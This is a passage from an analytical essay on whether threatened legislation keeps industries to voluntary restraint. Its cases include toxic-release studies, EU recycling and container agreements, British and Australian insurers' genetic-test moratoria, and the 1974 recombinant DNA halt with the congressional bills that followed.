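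Without such comparisons, it is hard to tell whether a threat changed firms' behavior. Olmstead and Rhode studied the summer of 1920, when oil companies on the American west coast appeared to keep prices down in the face of possible government involvement. They concluded that the hypothesis that this threat restrained prices was "nearly impossible to test" (quoted in Ellison and Wolfram).

### Conservation groups as a stand-in for the threat

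Maxwell and colleagues tested their model on factories' releases of 17 toxic chemicals between 1987 and 1992. Releases fell by 40% over the period even though, according to the economists, the chemicals were unregulated. As a proxy for the threat, they used each state's membership in two conservation groups, the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council, per thousand residents. In the model, firms restrain themselves more when the public can organise easily, and a state with many members already has an organisation in place.

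Membership averaged 2.2 per thousand and ranged from 0.3 to 8.2. States with more members had lower releases for each dollar of goods that their main polluting industries shipped. Each additional member per thousand was associated with a release rate lower by about 5% of the average. After allowing for membership, the rate fell across the states by about 9% of the average each year. If membership is a good proxy for the threat, differences in the threat explain some of the variation between states but not much of the national decline, unless the threat was rising in most states at once.

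Maxwell and colleagues think that a federal reporting law made campaigns for further legislation more likely. From 1987 the law required factories to report their toxic releases, and the government published the first figures in June 1989, which made it much easier for people to find out what a local factory was doing. They also point out that release rates converged in every state but Montana, where they suggest that the public still found organising too difficult. However, this explanation relies on one state, and without data from before 1987 no one can check whether releases were already falling before the law.

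The reporting law may also have worked without any threat of further legislation. Maxwell and colleagues cite an event study by Hamilton, who found that companies reporting releases lost an average of $4.1 million in stock value on the day the figures came out. They also cite Konar and Cohen, who found that the companies whose shares fell most later cut their releases more than others in their industry. Investors may have been anticipating new laws, or worried about lawsuits, clean-up costs or lost customers. A company trying to reassure investors would cut its releases in either case.

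Membership in conservation groups is an imperfect proxy for the threat of legislation, because members also sue factories, embarrass them in local newspapers, and choose what to buy. A state with many members may also enforce existing federal rules more strictly, as Maxwell and colleagues acknowledge. Because pollution might itself affect how many people join, they predicted each state's membership from other facts, such as how many residents had a degree and how the state had voted in 1988, and used the prediction in place of the actual count. This solves the problem only if those facts affect pollution through membership alone, and well-educated states may simply attract cleaner factories.

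In February 1991 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked companies to cut their releases of 17 chemicals from 1988 levels by a third by 1992 and by half by 1995. Companies faced no penalty for refusing. Releases of these chemicals fell by 42% from 1991 to 1994, while releases of the other chemicals that factories had to report fell by 22%. Maxwell and colleagues suggest that the request signalled a greater threat of federal regulation, though the EPA also offered favourable publicity and technical help.

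The threat never lifted in these years, so the study can't show what firms would have done if it had. The closest case is a small dip in conservation group membership in many states in 1991 and 1992, when releases kept falling. This is weak evidence about how firms respond to a reduced threat, because the dip was small, the EPA's request arrived at the same time, and a factory that has already changed its process has little reason to change it back.

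### Promises made under an explicit threat

Prices and releases show what firms did, but not whether they kept their promises. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Short and Toffel studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 to learn when those that had committed to self-regulation improved their compliance.

Facilities were more likely to keep their commitments when regulators closely monitored them and their competitors. They were also more likely to do so if they had committed without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with poor compliance records were less likely to keep their commitments. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can draw on an organisation's own sense of what it ought to do, but can't replace enforcement.

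The result on explicit threats counts against a crude version of the common view, in which a stronger threat always produces better conduct. It is weaker evidence against the view in general, because the threats were of penalties under an existing law for particular facilities, not of a new law for a whole industry. Regulators are also more likely to threaten facilities they have reason to distrust, so part of the difference may come from which facilities received threats.

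The importance of monitoring is the finding that carries over best to moratoria. In the three-firm example, a pause held only because a breach would make a law more likely, and legislators can't react to a breach they don't know about. The facilities that Short and Toffel studied kept their commitments more often when someone was in a position to notice a breach. Under an explicit threat, a firm may make a promise it doesn't intend to keep, and without inspection it is hard to tell that firm from the others until much later.

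### Does voluntary restraint reduce the demand for law?

The research above concerns how the threat of legislation changes what firms do. But firms gain from restraint only if it changes what the public and officials want. Researchers can test this with experiments, randomly varying what people read about a company's voluntary efforts and then asking whether they still want a law. Random assignment removes the main problem with the statistical studies, where the threat always arrives together with other events.

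*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2019) reports experiments on how voters, activists and government officials respond to voluntary environmental programmes, in which companies agree to restrain themselves more than the law requires. Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter government regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined.

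The models predict this, because a law would still add a lot if half of the industry stayed out of a moratorium. The companies that joined would then have held back without getting much protection from legislation. A company that halts an activity alone may therefore earn goodwill but do little to hold off a law, which weakens its reason to continue the halt.

The threat behind a moratorium can last only if the people whom the halt satisfied demand a law again after a breach. The experiments measured how people respond to a programme that is in place, not how they would respond when it lapsed, perhaps years later and with less publicity than the original announcement. Participants' answers also don't bind them, so an official who tells a researcher that a law seems less urgent may still vote for it when constituents complain.

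Across these studies, firms under threat appear to have held back, most clearly the card issuers. None of the studies shows firms returning to their old conduct because a threat had passed. Card rates and antibiotic prices kept falling after the threats passed, and the toxic chemicals study does not cover a time when a threat passed.

These studies all concern prices and emissions rather than a complete halt. A bank can give up two percentage points of interest and still make money on every card, whereas a company that halts an activity gives up all of its income from it. Competition kept card rates down after Congress lost interest in the issue, because a bank that raised them would have lost customers. In a moratorium, competition pushes companies to resume, because the first to do so may take the whole market. The tendency of prices and emissions to stay down after a threat has passed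 is therefore a poor guide to how long a halt would last.

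## Agreements that industries made with governments in place of a law

An agreement between an industry and a government is closer to a moratorium than price restraint is, because it has written terms and often an end date. Outsiders can check whether the industry kept the terms and what it did after officials stopped talking about a law. The closest match to an industry-wide halt is insurers' promise to ignore most genetic test results, which they made in Britain from 2001 and in Australia from 2019. Researchers have also studied European agreements on recycling and freight containers to learn whether a threatened law makes an industry regulate itself, though those industries didn't halt anything.

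### What happens to the threat after the agreement

Héritier and Eckert (2008), in *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, compared voluntary environmental agreements in the European PVC plastic and paper industries. They found that the threat of legislation made companies willing to regulate themselves, but once an agreement had headed off a law, companies carried out the agreement under only a weak threat.

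In July 2000 the European Commission, the EU's executive, published a consultation paper on PVC, the plastic in many pipes and window frames. The options it set out ranged from voluntary commitments to binding law. The industry promised to recycle 200,000 tonnes of used PVC a year by 2010 and to stop using lead as an additive by 2015. Paper companies promised that Europe would recycle 56% of its paper by 2005.

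Promises with deadlines like these easily outlast the threat of a law. Each European Commission serves for five years, so the commissioners who raised the prospect of a PVC law would have left office long before 2010. The Commission can only propose laws, and the member states and the European Parliament usually take years to pass them. A company that fell behind in 2007 would have had little reason to fear a law before the deadline. In the models, restraint lasts only if the threat would return after a breach, and here it would have returned slowly, if at all.

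The two sectors did not perform equally well, which Héritier and Eckert attribute to different market incentives. Paper mills buy waste paper as a raw material, so a large part of the recycling pays for itself. Old window frames are expensive to collect and sort, and new PVC is cheap. If market incentives determine how well companies keep their promises once the threat of legislation has weakened, a moratorium is less likely to hold than either sector's agreement, because competition tends to undermine it.

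### The record of 161 schemes

In 2015 the RSPB, a British charity that campaigns for nature and for laws to protect it, reviewed a much larger set than these two sectors. It wrote the review in response to a UK government policy of regulating only as a last resort. It therefore had an interest in finding that voluntary schemes fail, although three outside academics read a draft.

No one keeps a register of voluntary schemes, so the RSPB's *Using regulation as a last resort* found them by searching Google and Google Scholar for phrases such as "voluntary agreement" and "industry self-regulation", then looked for evidence of each scheme's results. It scored the 161 schemes for which it had enough information. More than two-thirds dealt with the environment, and more than half came from the EU. The evidence included newspaper articles, press releases and academic papers and was not graded for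 quality, so some scores rest on what an industry reported about itself.

The review scored each scheme on whether it met its targets, how ambitious the targets were, and how many companies took part. An invented example in the review shows why all three matter. Suppose a government wants an industry to cut emissions by 20%. Half the companies join a scheme with that target, and 80% of those meet it. The industry's emissions fall by only 8%, even though the scheme looks successful.

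Of the 161 schemes, 82% scored low on at least one of the three measures. The researchers think the true share is higher, because they could judge only 16% of the schemes on all three. Among the schemes whose ambition they could judge, 78% scored low on it, often because the targets required little more than companies would have done anyway.

Schemes did better when they ran alongside related laws or financial incentives, or under a credible threat of regulation. Of these schemes, 34% had no low score on any measure the researchers could apply, compared with 8% of the rest. On a scale from 0 to 1, schemes under a threat averaged 0.40, schemes alongside laws or incentives averaged 0.41, and the rest averaged 0.17. On these figures, a threat worked about as well as a law or financial incentive, but most schemes under a threat still scored low on at least one measure.

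The RSPB calls this result only indicative. The researchers found information about pressure for only 39% of the schemes and put all the others in one group, which mixes schemes that faced no threat with schemes whose threat nobody recorded. Schemes with evidence on more measures also had higher average scores, which suggests that part of the gap reflects how closely people had studied a scheme. Because each scheme has a single set of scores, the review can't show whether schemes got worse after a threat ended.

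The RSPB advises against voluntary schemes where nearly every company must take part, or where the harm could be irreversible or is poorly understood. Those are common reasons for wanting a moratorium, so if the advice is right, voluntary schemes are least suitable where people most often propose a halt.

### A threat that broke up an agreement

The agreements on PVC and paper spared the companies a law they did not want. *Political Contestation in the Shadow of Hierarchy* (Meyer, 2012) describes an agreement that collapsed. The threatened law in that case would have made the agreement itself compulsory.

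European freight companies used many incompatible containers in the 1990s. The standard international container wastes space when it carries the pallets common in Europe, and each branch of transport had developed its own alternatives. Companies that combine rail and road transport had the most to gain from a common design, because they constantly move freight between the two. They met in a technical committee of CEN, the European standards body, and in May 1997 provisionally agreed on a long and a short container. The new design would hold up to 33 pallets, while the comparable international container holds 25.

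In 2003 the European Commission proposed to recognise the container design as an official European standard. Companies could still use other containers, but the Commission hinted at further legislation to promote the new one and wouldn't say what it had in mind. Rumours spread that governments would offer tax breaks for it, or that the Commission would allow other containers for only a few more years. The industry took the threat seriously, partly because the Commission's transport department had a reputation for imposing laws.

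Barge, coastal shipping and road haulage companies had mostly stayed out of the committee, since taking part was expensive and the standard was optional. They now joined to change the design or stop it. The barge operators complained that many barges would lose a quarter of their capacity, because they would have room for only three of the wider containers side by side instead of four. The design lost its majority, and CEN never held a vote.

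The proposal also gave opponents new places to block the standard. The Council, where the member states' governments meet, dropped the proposal after one round of discussion. The European Parliament supported it, but voted to make the container narrower so that it would fit into ships, which meant that it could no longer hold the pallets for which the committee had designed it. After a new Commission took office, supporters of a different transport policy became dominant in the transport department, and in March 2008 the Commission withdrew the proposal. The Commission had also begun to permit a 45-foot container that shipping companies wanted, so the attempt to tighten the rules ended with looser ones, as Meyer (2013) points out.

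Meyer gives two reasons. First, not every company wanted to avoid legislation, since some of the rail and road companies may have welcomed a law that favoured their container. Second, competitors agree more easily in a small group with similar interests, whereas a credible threat brings in everyone whom the law would bind, and they may want incompatible things. Meyer concludes that a threat of intervention is neither necessary nor sufficient for self-regulation, though he warns against reading this as a case for leaving industries alone.

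The case is good evidence that an industry can reach at least a provisional agreement before anyone threatens it, but weaker evidence that the threat destroyed the agreement. The industry had still not adopted the design when the Commission made its proposal, six years after the provisional deal, so the project may already have been failing. However, the new opponents arrived just after the threat, which supports Meyer's account, as do the 18 interviews behind it.

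The threat also differed from the one in the models, where the voluntary version is milder than the law. Here the law would have required the container that the committee had already designed, so a barge company could not escape the requirement by adopting the container early, and it did better to fight both the law and the voluntary standard. A legislature could create the same problem by threatening to turn a voluntary moratorium into a permanent ban on identical terms. Companies that had ignored the moratorium would then have a reason to join the talks and argue about which activities it covered. But a halt should survive such an argument better than the container did, because agreeing to stop is simpler than agreeing on one design out of many.

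### British insurers and genetic tests

Life insurers charge people according to their risk of dying early, and a genetic test can reveal a high risk in someone who is still healthy. The clearest example is Huntington's disease, a fatal brain disease that almost everyone with the faulty gene eventually develops. An insurer that sees such a result will charge more or refuse cover, but one that can't see it may sell large policies at the ordinary price to people who know they are likely to die young. Economists call this adverse selection, and it is why insurers insist on financial limits when they agree to ignore test results.

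In October 2000 a British government committee approved insurers' use of a test for Huntington's disease. Within months a committee of MPs called for a moratorium of at least two years on the use of genetic test results. The Human Genetics Commission, which advised the government, wanted at least three years and doubted that the industry could regulate itself. In October 2001 the Association of British Insurers, the industry's trade body, agreed a five-year moratorium with the government.

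Insurers agreed to ignore the results of predictive tests, which show a risk of future illness, for life policies of up to £500,000 and critical illness policies of up to £300,000. Above those limits, they could use only tests that the government's committee had approved. They could still ask about family medical history, which reveals some of the same risk.

Advisers and a parliamentary committee pressed for restraint before the insurers agreed to it, which fits the common view, but the government had not introduced a bill. The insurers and the government then extended the moratorium in 2005, 2008, 2011 and 2014, each time well before it ran out. In 2018 they replaced it with a code that has no end date and provides for a review every three years. Under the code, insurers may ask for only one predictive result, for Huntington's disease, and only for life policies above £500,000.

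Parliament had an opportunity to legislate in 2010, when it gathered Britain's discrimination laws into the Equality Act, but it left out discrimination over genetic risk. The insurers' moratorium was nine years old by then, and a law would have added little to what they were already doing. The extensions of 2011 and 2014 came after that opportunity had passed, so the insurers did not need an approaching bill to continue.

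Insurers may have kept to the agreement because ministers could still have legislated if they had stopped. They also gave up very little. Suppose that one applicant in 1,000 has a test result that multiplies the expected claim by five. An insurer that ignores the results will pay 0.4% more in claims than if every applicant had an ordinary risk. Using the results could save it at most that much, and less if family history already revealed some of the risk, and it would risk a public scandal and a quarrel with the government.

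If one applicant in 50 had such a result, the extra cost would be 8%. An insurer that used test results could then undercut its competitors, who would be left with more of the high-risk customers. The figures are invented, but they show why the British record is weak evidence about expensive halts. Cheap genetic testing could make the restraint expensive, which would give insurers a much stronger motive to abandon it.

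### Australia replaces its moratorium with a law

Australian life insurers adopted a similar moratorium in July 2019 through their trade body, the Financial Services Council. A parliamentary committee had pressed for one the year before and had asked the government to keep reviewing whether a law was needed. Like the British moratorium, it covered policies up to fixed limits and was due to end on a set date, in June 2024. The industry ran it without the formal agreement with government that the British insurers had.

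Government-funded researchers led by Jane Tiller at Monash University evaluated the moratorium. Their final report, in 2023, found that the limits were too low for many people and that patients and their doctors still worried about insurance. It recommended legislation. The Financial Services Council extended the moratorium beyond June 2024, and in September that year the government announced that it would ban the practice.

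The government introduced its bill in November 2025. Parliament passed it on 1 April 2026, and it received Royal Assent a week later, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Protecting genetic information is no joke* (2026). The ban took effect on 8 October 2026. It carries penalties of up to A$1.65 million, according to Cueto's *Genetic testing ban for life insurers now in force* (2026). The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the financial regulator, enforces the ban.

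| | British code, 2018 | Australian moratorium, 2019 | Australian law, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life cover for which insurers ignore results | up to £500,000 | up to A$500,000 | any amount |
| Critical illness cover | up to £300,000 | up to A$200,000 | any amount |
| End date | none | June 2024, later extended | none |
| Review | every three years | one evaluation, final report in 2023 | every five years |
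| Enforcement | industry, under an agreement with government | industry | ASIC |

The law also covers more. Insurers may not use the fact that a person or their relative has had a genetic test or been advised by a doctor to have one, according to the Progress Educational Trust's *Australia bans life insurance providers from using genetic data to restrict coverage* (2026). Breaking the law is a strict liability offence, so prosecutors don't have to prove intent. Customers can still volunteer a result in writing, and an insurer may use it if this doesn't count against them, so a person who has tested negative for a disease that runs in the family can still benefit. Disputes go to the Australian Financial Complaints Authority, and the law requires a review every five years, according to LSJ's *Genetic testing results now protected from life insurers*.

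The Australian Treasury's *Legislation passed to ban the use of adverse genetic testing results* (2026) gives the reason for the law as the fear of losing insurance, which can put people off a test that might save their lives, rather than any collapse of the moratorium. A voluntary promise is poorly suited to removing that fear, because a test result lasts for life and someone who takes a test at 25 may not apply for insurance until 40. In 2021, a promise that ran to 2024 was of little use to that person, even if insurers kept it. In 2009, a House of Lords committee saw the same weakness in the British moratorium and asked for a promise covering tests that people took while it was in force.

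Like ByteDance, the insurers restrained themselves and got a law anyway. They had seven years without one, but they were already ignoring most results, so the delay preserved little beyond their use of results for large policies.

The Australian insurers' conduct after September 2024 fits the common view less well. Restraint could no longer prevent the ban, and in the three-firm example every firm would then have resumed. The insurers did not resume in the two years before the ban took effect. They could still hope to influence its details, and using the results of a few applicants for a short time would have earned them little money and a lot of bad publicity. So the case does show restraint continuing after it could no longer prevent a law, but only where the firms gave up little by it.

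### Irish insurers and cancer survivors

In 2023 Insurance Ireland, the Irish insurance industry's trade body, adopted a code for people who had recovered from cancer and needed mortgage protection insurance, which pays off a home loan if the borrower dies. A statute on the same subject took effect on 15 October 2026. William Fry's *New Statutory “Right To Be Forgotten” For Mortgage Protection Insurance* (2026) describes the statute as largely following the code.

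The law is somewhat more generous than the insurers' code. Under the code, insurers ignored a past cancer once seven years had passed since treatment ended, or five years if the patient had been under 18 at diagnosis, for cover of up to €500,000. The Journal's *Cancer survivors now have 'right to be forgotten'* reports that the law reduces the period to five years for everyone and raises the limit to €650,000. Insurance Ireland welcomed the law.

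The code also weakened the case against a law, an effect that restraint can have in the models. Irish insurers had operated under the code for three years, so they could hardly have argued that a slightly stricter version was unworkable. The government could also use the code's text as a starting point for drafting a law.

Successful restraint doesn't always lead to a law. British ministers had a much longer record of insurers coping without test results, yet by 2018 they had chosen to renew the agreement instead of legislating. British insurers had offered more than the Australians, including higher limits for critical illness cover and eventually a code without an expiry date, so campaigners had less to ask Parliament for.

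## Recombinant DNA research and the bills in Congress

Unlike the insurers, the biologists who put off some gene-splicing experiments in 1974 were competing with one another to do that work, and no legislator had asked them to stop. Congress took a serious interest only after they had replaced the halt with rules. The case therefore shows what a threat of legislation adds when people are already restraining themselves.

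### The halt of 1974

Recombinant DNA is DNA that researchers have assembled from more than one source, often from different species. They cut the source DNA with bacterial enzymes. In 1972 researchers in California found that one of these enzymes leaves "sticky" ends, so any two pieces cut with it will join. A researcher can use the enzyme to attach a foreign gene to a plasmid, a small ring of bacterial DNA, and put the plasmid into a bacterium, which copies the gene whenever it divides. The usual host was *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut and exchanges genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease.

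In July 1974, Berg and his ten co-signers asked colleagues in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to plasmids or other viral DNA. They asked colleagues only to weigh carefully any plan to put ordinary animal DNA into bacteria, so the halt left much of the field open. They also asked the NIH to have guidelines written and proposed an international meeting early in 1975, so everyone could see roughly when the halt would end.

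Berg had already postponed part of an experiment of his own after consulting other scientists, according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) by Donald Fredrickson, who took part in this history as director of the NIH from 1975. In 1971 Berg was preparing to splice genes into SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and a colleague telephoned to warn him against putting it into a bacterium that lives in people. By 1974 other laboratories were asking for plasmids to do the same type of experiment. Berg was "really shocked", as Time's *Doomsday* quoted him in 1977, and his committee agreed on the halt in April 1974.

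The scientists faced no bill at the time. *Germ-Line Gene Editing and Congressional Reaction in Context* (Spivak, Cohen and Adashi, 2017), a review of how Congress reacted to four biomedical breakthroughs, dates the first legislative response on recombinant DNA to late 1975. Judging by the timing, the threat of a law did not start this halt. Berg's private decision in 1971 is even stronger evidence of sincere concern, because hardly anyone outside his field knew of the experiment.

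It is harder to explain why the halt held. Laboratories competed fiercely, and an earlier promise among the same scientists had failed. In the early 1970s the NIH began sharing certain hybrid viruses only with researchers who agreed in writing to handle them carefully, and Fredrickson reports that a number of them broke the agreement. Yet the National Library of Medicine states that everyone observed the 1974 halt.

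Scientists most likely observed the moratorium because they had nothing to gain by breaking it. A scientist benefits from an experiment mainly by publishing it, and publishing one of the deferred experiments would have revealed who had done it. A company, by contrast, can keep its work secret and still profit from it. The moratorium was also short, and scientists could foresee its end from the start. Some may have worried about losing their grants, but the NIH had not yet made any rule about the experiments.

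### Lawyers at Asilomar

About 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975 to decide whether to end the moratorium. Alexander Capron, a law professor the organisers had invited, recalled fifty years later that most of those present were more excited about the work ahead than concerned about the dangers (Michigan Public, 2025). On the second day James Watson, who had signed the letter, called for an end to the moratorium. Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, immediately asked him what had changed in six months.

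Two British scientists presented evidence that K-12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli*, was unlikely to pass its plasmids to other gut bacteria. The biologist Sydney Brenner urged colleagues to use microbes too weak to survive outside the laboratory, and one group stayed up that night designing a safer virus for carrying genes. But the virus existed only on paper, and nobody had measured the dangers that had prompted the letter. If the scientists had been concerned only about danger, they would probably have waited longer. Their eagerness to resume the research helps explain why they accepted a promise of safeguards in place of evidence.

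The law came up repeatedly. On the first day Harold Green, a Washington lawyer, told the scientists that the government would ultimately decide policy. On the second, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg worried that the strict rules proposed by one working group would end up "crystallizing into legislation". On the third evening Capron told them that some regulation was necessary. Roger Dworkin, another law professor, explained how courts might hold them liable for injuries, and suggested that the Secretary of Labor, whose department oversaw workplace safety, might have the final say over their research.

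Fredrickson was not at the meeting, but he used the tape recordings and interviewed participants. He writes that the lawyers' predictions made the scientists more determined to unite and show the world that they could finish what they had begun. The next morning they voted overwhelmingly for Brenner's motion: "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." Only four or five opposed the organisers' full statement.

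By February 1975 there was therefore a threat of a sort, though it came from courts and labour officials as much as from Congress. It arrived as the halt was ending and helped the scientists agree on rules for resuming. It seems to have had the opposite effect on Lederberg, who voted against the statement. In the economists' models, restraint makes a law less likely, but Lederberg feared that written rules would give legislators a ready-made text, as the Irish insurers' code did half a century later.

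Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* reports that the historian Luis Campos described three competing memories of Asilomar at a fiftieth-anniversary meeting in 2025. Some people remember it as a model of responsible self-government, some as needless harm to science, and others as an elitist and self-serving attempt to subvert regulation. The last group's charge that scientists were forestalling a law fits the conference better than it fits the halt, because the scientists had just heard lawyers predict regulation when they voted on the rules.

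The scientists had also made the decision without the public. Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists, sent the conference an open letter asking it to continue the moratorium until the public could take part, but the participants never formally discussed the letter. According to an anniversary essay excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, this approach won scientists autonomy in the short run but eventually bred distrust.

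### Restraint that invited a law

The voluntary halt helped to bring about the threat of legislation, whereas the common view expects the threat to come first. The biochemist Stanley Cohen, who signed the call for the halt, complained that people had taken an unprecedented act of caution as a sign that danger was likely. Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, a 1977 attack on regulation, quotes him and concludes that the biologists had inadvertently prompted the calls for a law. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) begins with Berg's reluctance to say whether he regretted speaking out, given the outcry and threats of regulation that followed.

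Senator Edward Kennedy began hearings in April 1975, two months after Asilomar. He thought the scientists there "were making public policy" in private. Late that year he introduced a bill with two Republican senators, Richard Schweiker and Jacob Javits, to set up a commission that would study new biomedical research. The Senate passed it in May 1976, but the House did not. The bill would not have restricted any experiments, so it was barely a threat in itself, but it showed that Congress was paying attention.

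In the experiments by Malhotra and his colleagues, voluntary programmes made people less inclined to want a law. Those programmes concerned pollution, which people already knew about. The scientists' restraint had the opposite effect, probably because it told the public about a danger that few had heard of. A company or profession that halts an unfamiliar activity faces the same risk, so one that cared only about avoiding legislation might do better to say nothing.

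### Guidelines and a city council

On 28 February 1975, the day after the vote at Asilomar, a new NIH advisory committee adopted the conference's statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. The permanent rules took another sixteen months. Fredrickson writes in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that by the spring of 1976 the Asilomar agreements were "losing their hold on the scientists".

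If Fredrickson is right, this is the best evidence in the case that voluntary restraint weakens without the threat of legal penalties. No pending bill would have punished scientists for ignoring the agreements. But he mentions it while defending his decision to issue the rules before finishing an environmental impact statement, which critics said the law required. He had a reason to make the situation sound urgent, and he gives no examples. He also says that opponents in several communities were threatening to regulate or ban the research locally unless federal standards came soon. That threat of local law did hurry the NIH.

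The NIH issued its Guidelines on 23 June 1976. They banned some experiments and prohibited the release of recombinant organisms into the environment. They assigned the rest to four levels of containment, from ordinary good practice (P1) to sealed laboratories with airlocks and showers (P4), and required weakened bacteria for riskier work. The Guidelines were stricter than the Asilomar agreements in several respects, but they were not regulations, and the NIH could impose them only on research it funded. Other federal agencies later agreed to require them of the researchers they funded.

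Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, was not satisfied with the Guidelines. He warned that something might crawl out of a Harvard laboratory, "such as a Frankenstein". In the summer of 1976 the city council secured a three-month moratorium, later extended by four months, while a board of citizens studied the question. In February 1977 the council passed an ordinance that let the work resume under rules slightly stricter than the Guidelines.

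The sources disagree about whether this moratorium was voluntary. Time reported that Harvard and MIT agreed to it at the council's request, and that it covered only research at P3, the second-highest level of containment. Chira writes in *Red Tape and DNA*, a 1978 article in Harvard's student newspaper, that the council imposed it on all recombinant DNA research. If Time is right, the universities accepted a voluntary halt while the council could have banned the research.

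Cambridge allows a comparison that most cases don't. Researchers at Harvard and at the University of California worked in the same field, and the Guidelines governed federally funded work at both. Only the Harvard researchers faced a hostile city council, and only they stopped. They evidently didn't stop out of concern about the danger, since many Harvard professors bitterly resented the halt, and researchers in one laboratory complained that a California group had made a discovery in the spring of 1977 that they could have pursued themselves. The halt depended on local legislators and ended when the council passed a permissive law.

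Other places besides Cambridge also regulated the research. The National Library of Medicine states that none of the federal, state or local proposals of the 1970s became law, but Spivak and colleagues list state laws in Maryland and New York and local rules in six communities, including Berkeley and Princeton. For universities, dozens of different local rules would have been worse than a single federal one.

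### The federal bills

The first bill that would have restricted experiments came in February 1977. Fredrickson counts twelve bills on recombinant DNA in the Congress of 1977–78, and Spivak and colleagues, starting in mid-1976, count fourteen. The table lists the main bills, with Kennedy's earlier bill for comparison.

| Bill | Sponsors and date | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|
| S. 2515 | Kennedy, Schweiker and Javits, late 1975 | a commission to study new biomedical research |
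| S. 621 and H.R. 3191 | Senator Dale Bumpers and Representative Richard Ottinger, early 1977 | liability for any injury, regardless of fault; no patents without following the Guidelines and disclosing the work in full |
| S. 1217, as introduced | the Carter administration, through Kennedy, April 1977 | licences and inspections for all laboratories; local rules allowed if at least as strict |
| S. 1217, as Kennedy revised it | Kennedy, 1977 | a federal commission to license laboratories; fines of up to $10,000 a day for each violation |
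| Interim bill | Representatives Harley Staggers and Paul Rogers, 1978 | the Guidelines for everyone for two years; fines of $5,000; stricter local rules only if necessary to protect health or the environment |

Scientists were slow to take these proposals seriously. On 23 February 1977 the NIH invited leading scientists to read passages from the planned legislation, including its heavy penalties. Fredrickson writes that their remaining indifference ended two weeks later, at an angry public forum in Washington. By then outside observers expected a statute. Environmental Law Reporter's *Recombinant DNA Research* (1977) described a near-consensus that some form of federal law would control the research, and predicted that the law would take final shape very soon. So the threat of legislation dates from about March 1977, two years after the halt had ended.

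The scientists responded by lobbying. In June 1977, 137 participants in the annual conference where scientists had first raised the alarm in 1973 signed a letter to Congress opposing Kennedy's bill. Some compared the bill to Lysenkoism, the doctrine used to suppress genetics in the Soviet Union under Stalin. Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal group that might have been expected to support Kennedy, also condemned it. The scientists did not offer to halt research again if Congress dropped the bills. They were already following the Guidelines, and by then many thought the Guidelines were too strict.

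The bills would have changed little about how grantees worked. In *The Recombinant DNA Act*, a memo explaining the Staggers–Rogers bill, Zimmerman writes that nobody in the debate ever proposed safety standards other than the NIH's. The bills added enforcement through inspectors, fines and in some cases licences. A researcher who already obeyed the Guidelines would have lost little under a law except independence, which scientists valued highly.

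Universities wanted a federal law if it overrode local ones. Harvard and two other universities formed a group called Friends of DNA, which hired a lobbyist and sent a newsletter to about 75 universities. When an amendment weakened the federal preemption clause in the House bill, Harvard withdrew its support. Staggers then asked a Harvard lobbyist to draft a new version. Like the firm in the three-firm example that would profit from a statute, Harvard was unlikely to be moved by a threat of federal legislation. It feared regulation by the Cambridge city council and hoped that Congress would prevent it.

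Disagreement over preemption did much to kill the bills. Environmental groups opposed a strong federal override of local rules, and Kennedy insisted that local governments should be free to set stricter ones. But Senate aides told Chira in 1978 that Kennedy's bill would probably not pass without some form of override. Kennedy lost enthusiasm, and there were rumours that he might withdraw the bill. Zimmerman, who worked for the House subcommittee behind the rival bill, blames the failures of 1977 on many scientists' misunderstanding of administrative law and on the flood of amendments on minor procedural points that committees had to deal with.

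In May 1978 Kennedy and another senator tried to avoid the need for a new statute by asking Joseph Califano, the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare, to impose the Guidelines on everyone under an existing law against communicable disease. His department replied that this might exceed his authority. Its lawyers had reason to doubt that he had the authority, because the law would apply only if the products of the research could cause human disease, and scientists were becoming less convinced that they could.

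Scientists' change of opinion about the risks weakened the case for every bill. Experts on infection who met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977 largely dismissed the idea that the K-12 strain of E. coli could cause an epidemic. Also in 1977, researchers isolated the rat insulin gene and copied it in bacteria, and in 1978 others used recombinant DNA to make human insulin. Spivak and colleagues suggest that such visible benefits may have outweighed the ethical concerns. Congress adjourned in 1978 without passing any of the bills.

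### Companies outside the Guidelines

The bills mattered most for private companies. University scientists had a reason to follow the Guidelines whatever Congress did, because they could lose their grants if they ignored them. But violations were not detected reliably. In one case at Harvard, nobody reported a researcher accused of working without adequate containment until a local resident complained to the NIH. Official reports later found that he had essentially followed the Guidelines but had not obtained the NIH's approval.

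A drug company using its own money could do any experiment it liked. George Wald, a Harvard biologist who wanted controls, pointed out that a university scientist could also escape the Guidelines by taking private funding. If voluntary restraint depends on the threat of legislation, as is commonly thought, we would expect companies to have followed the Guidelines while the bills were pending and stopped once the bills died.

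The House Subcommittee on Health and the Environment's *Bills H.R. 4759, H.R. 3191 and H.R. 4232* (1977), the transcript of a hearing on 17 March, records Fredrickson's testimony that the Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Association, the drug companies' trade body, had adopted the Guidelines as its standard for safe research. He testified six weeks after Bumpers introduced his bill, so the timing fits a response to the threat. But the association's adoption of the standard is weak evidence of what its members did in their laboratories. Fredrickson also said that the association was still surveying its members to find out how much of this research they were doing, and without that information nobody could know how well they complied.

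Companies apparently kept to the Guidelines after the bills died. In July 1982, more than three years after the last bill failed, the Congressional Research Service (1982) reported that most industries had decided to comply voluntarily. Many companies also submitted their research to the NIH for approval, although they were not required to.

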